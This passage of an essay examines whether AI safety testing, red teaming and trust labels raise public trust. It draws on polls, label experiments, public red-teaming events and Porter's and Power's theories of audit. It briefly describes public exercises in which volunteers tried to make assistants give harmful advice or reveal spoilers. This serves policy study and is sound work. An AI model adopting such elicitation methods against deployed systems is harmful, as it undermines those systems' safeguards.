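Someone who distrusts AI completely can agree with such a statement and still distrust AI almost completely. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, the share who said such assurances would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72% to 80%, while people became less trusting of AI. The researchers link the rise to growing worry about AI's risks, which seems right, since worried people have more reason to want checks.

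American pollsters mostly ask whether people want testing. In a 2025 Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. Vigers and Lall also report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that only 31% trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions. When Gallup repeated the study with 3,152 adults in June 2026, more respondents considered themselves knowledgeable about AI, but trust was still low and had barely changed (*SCSP American Priorities for AI*, 2026). In a separate 2026 survey, Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined.

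Support for testing depends a lot on the question asked. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of 1,690 adults supported requiring an independent review of the most powerful systems before release. The four answer options did not include "not sure". AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), an advocacy group's poll from the same month, asked 1,007 likely voters about a formal safety review, gave them arguments on both sides and let them say they weren't sure. Support was 65%. Both polls found a clear majority in favor, but the 89% figure is weak evidence of its size.

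Verasight also asked people whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether an Anthropic model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Most people may want AI to be tested without having a view on whose assessment is correct.

### What labels do in experiments

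Experimenters can show one group a tested product and another group an untested one, then compare how much each group trusts its product. They usually summarise the testing in a label or certificate, because few people would read a system card. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) interviewed people about such labels, and the most popular idea was a label from an unbiased third party.

People may like the idea of certification but ignore the certificate itself. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used an automated financial adviser said certification was very important when choosing one. To test the effect of certification, they asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much an adviser should invest. Some got an automated adviser with no information about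 quality checks. Others got the same adviser with either a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars, or a mathematical proof that it would follow the client's wishes. The rest got a certified human adviser.

| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested | Median sum invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, no checks mentioned | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
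| Automated, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Automated, mathematically proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust. The differences between the sums invested with the three automated advisers could be due to chance, although Tausch and colleagues suspect from the median of €65,000 that the proof had some effect on behaviour. The money was imaginary, so participants had little reason to study the certificate. They had also read that it did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, which may have cancelled any reassurance it gave.

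In three other experiments, reported in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), a simple "trustworthy AI" label did raise both trust and people's stated intention to use a system. Labels that listed the principles behind them worked better. The first experiment had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages, with an average age of 28. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less. If real labels work this way, a testing scheme could lower trust in every product that hasn't been through it. This would be unfair to companies that couldn't afford testing, though not to those that refused it.

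In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) asked a hundred people to rate fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a green, yellow or red traffic-light label and some with no label. Trust rose from red to green, and so did the price people said they would pay. Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones, so without information they assumed that a product was middling.

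The reason the label worked in only some of these experiments is unclear. Tausch and colleagues mention a theory that labels help only when trust is initially low, but this doesn't obviously explain the difference, since their own participants' trust was only moderate. A simpler explanation is that Pfeuffer showed each person every colour in turn, which made the colour hard to ignore, while each of Tausch's participants saw a single adviser.

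All three teams relied mainly on what people said about products they couldn't really use. *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026) describes an experiment on AI-assisted decisions which confirmed that the trust people report is separate from how far they rely on the AI, and recommends measuring both. In the robo-adviser experiment, reported trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in the sums people handed over.

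No participant in these experiments saw a red-team report. At most, the results support the claim that a simple mark of approval sometimes raises the trust people say they have.

### After a published failure

A published failure may change people's trust in the product, its developer and its testers, though not necessarily in the same direction.

A bad test result almost certainly lowers trust in the product. After Tausch's participants had invested their imaginary money, half learned that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated its dependability at 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, even though they had read that the market was partly responsible. The bad news affected trust far more than a certificate or a proof had. The researchers had expected the loss to hurt trust in a certified or proven adviser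 more, because people would feel let down, but they found no clear sign of that. Pfeuffer's red light, which is closer to a test result than a financial loss is, lowered trust below the level for an unlabelled product.

The evidence about trust in the developer is much weaker. Pfeuffer also asked people to rate the brands whose products they had seen, and the colour of the light made no difference. This shouldn't reassure companies, because the brands were 16 made-up words, each of which a participant had seen next to a single product, and many people had probably forgotten which logo went with which light. People would be less likely to forget that ChatGPT or Claude had helped plan an attack. Pfeuffer's experiment also can't show whether a company gains credit for publishing its own failure, because the label had no stated source.

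The only evidence here on trust in oversight comes from a study of labels that mark images as AI-made. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that users' trust in these labels proved fragile when a label was wrong. By analogy, people would lose trust in AI testers who passed a dangerous model, and testers who published a real failure in a model ought to gain trust. That is a reasonable guess, but none of these studies tested it.

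### Letting the public do the testing

People might accept an assessment because they took part in it, even if they couldn't judge the results. Participation would then be a source of legitimacy that doesn't depend on the testers' competence.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three red-teaming exercises from late 2024. The first, run online with NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant to make factual errors or plan nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. The second was the Arlington exercise behind NIST's unpublished report, whose testers came from the 30 top scorers in the first. Singapore's government then held an exercise on bias across nine countries and languages. It produced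 data for new benchmarks, and Kennedy and colleagues say the government is following up the gaps it revealed.

A public exercise has an advantage in a case like Singapore's because people who grew up with Malay or Tamil will recognise insults that a developer's staff in California may miss. Kennedy and colleagues also argue that public exercises help small companies that can't afford their own red teams, and that they let civil society keep some power to set the agenda.

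These are arguments rather than measurements of what the public thought afterwards, and several of their proponents work for Humane Intelligence, which organised the exercises. The participants were volunteers, and the organisers had specifically invited AI researchers, security professionals and lawyers, among others. Picking the 30 best scorers for Arlington made sense for finding failures, but it made the group less like the public. Organisers who want both skilled and representative participants probably need two groups.

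The harder problem is who decides what counts as a failure. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that most exercises follow the same steps: organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, and use the results to improve the model or test later ones. The company has already built the system by then, so the public can look for faults in it but has no say in whether it should exist or what it should do.

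Singh and colleagues ask whether such an exercise treats the public as people to protect or as a resource for the company to use. Suppose the broadband company invites 50 customers to attack its chatbot for an afternoon, and one of them is the woman hiding from her former husband. She may want to know why the chatbot can see her address at all rather than how to jailbreak it, but the form for reporting failures has no box for that question. The exercise could give the company 50 more testers without making it any more legitimate in her eyes.

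Singh and colleagues still see some value in these events, because people learn how AI systems fail and how to live with them. But this education mostly helps the participants. Participation would make an assessment more legitimate only if the public had some influence over what counts as harm and, preferably, how much of it is acceptable. Before deciding whether to launch, the company could ask its customers whether five leaked addresses a month is too many.

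### Why distrusted institutions like numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers when outsiders don't trust their judgment. His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. Railways, power companies and rival government agencies attacked its projects, and Congress wanted proof that the benefits exceeded the costs. The Corps responded with increasingly strict and uniform rules for calculating both. French state engineers also calculated, but they belonged to a secure elite and could rely more openly on their own judgment.

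AI companies are in the Corps' position. In Verasight's poll, 43% of adults thought the regulations AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought the main aim was to protect the public. A company with that reputation can't expect people to accept its experts' opinion that a model is safe, but it can publish a number, such as a refusal rate of 97.3%. Porter's theory would also explain why testers feel pressure to turn red teaming into an attack success rate. The rate appears to replace the testers' judgment, although it still depends on their choices.

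The theory explains why a company would want a number, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong. Porter also accepts that strict rules can restrain the officials who adopt them, much as a failure rate set before a test restrains a company.

The Corps produced its numbers for Congress and for opponents whose own engineers could challenge the calculations. Safety scores probably work in the same way. They give regulators, researchers and rival companies results they can challenge, but do little directly to raise trust among the 56% who have no opinion on whether a model is safe.

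### Audits that only comfort

In *The Audit Society* (1997), accounting professor Michael Power argues that many of the audits that spread through British hospitals, universities and local government in the 1980s and 1990s had become rituals. It is much easier to check whether a hospital has a system for monitoring treatment than whether it treats patients well, so auditors tend to inspect the system. This reassures people even though the treatment itself may go unexamined, and when an audit misses a disaster, they usually demand more audits.

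An auditor of this kind would visit the broadband company and confirm that it has a red-teaming policy, a named manager and a folder of signed reports, even if the chatbot still revealed addresses to anyone who asked about engineers' visits.

There is some evidence that people are more reassured by seals than they should be. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which shoppers took a website's seal as a sign that its products were good, although the seal covered only the site's business and security practices. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, summarises an experiment in which people trusted certified AI systems more before using them (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). A vendor's summary is a weak source, and the difference in vigilance is small, though in the direction Power would expect.

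Red teaming should be the hardest kind of audit to turn into an empty ritual, because testers attack the product rather than review its paperwork. The UK AI Security Institute's attacks on ChatGPT Agent were clearly more than a ritual, since they led to repairs. Red teaming becomes a ritual when a bad result would change nothing. The Belfer Center's count of findings that received no public response is a reason to worry that this is happening, but it isn't proof.

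Power's theory is also too pessimistic if read as a law. The pollution audits in Gujarat were close to pure ritual, but the reform made them informative within two years.

### When trust ought to fall

By Onora O'Neill's standard, trust should follow trustworthiness, so evidence that red teaming makes people trust AI less would not count against red teaming. For example, testing succeeds if it leads people to stop trusting a chatbot that gives away users' addresses.

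A little arithmetic makes the point stronger. Take a customer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot is sound, and a test that catches half of all leaky chatbots and never fails a sound one. There is a 25% chance that the test finds a leak, and then she will be certain that the chatbot isn't sound. There is a 75% chance that it finds nothing, and then her confidence will rise to 67%. Her average confidence after the test is:

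(25% × 0%) + (75% × 67%) = 50%

Before seeing the results, a sensible person who understands a test's reliability can't expect it to raise her trust in the product. Averaged over the possible results, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, her trust after the test equals her trust before it. If testing raised everyone's trust whatever the results, people would be responding to the existence of the test rather than its findings.

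The survey question about third parties doesn't separate the effect of being tested from the effect of passing, because a system that an independent third party has "assured" has presumably passed. Few people would say they'd be more willing to trust a system that had failed.

Testing can still raise trust for a good reason if the company fixes the problems testers find. The fixes improve the chatbot, so a customer who learns of them should trust it more, but only if she has some way of knowing they are real.

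The gap between people's trust in good products and their trust in bad ones is a better measure of success than their average trust. Pfeuffer's results are encouraging on this point, because people who knew more about AI trusted the green products more and the red ones less. The label therefore widened the gap most for the people best able to understand it. But Pfeuffer had assigned the colours at random, so if the fridges had been real, the people who responded most strongly to the labels would also have been the most misled.
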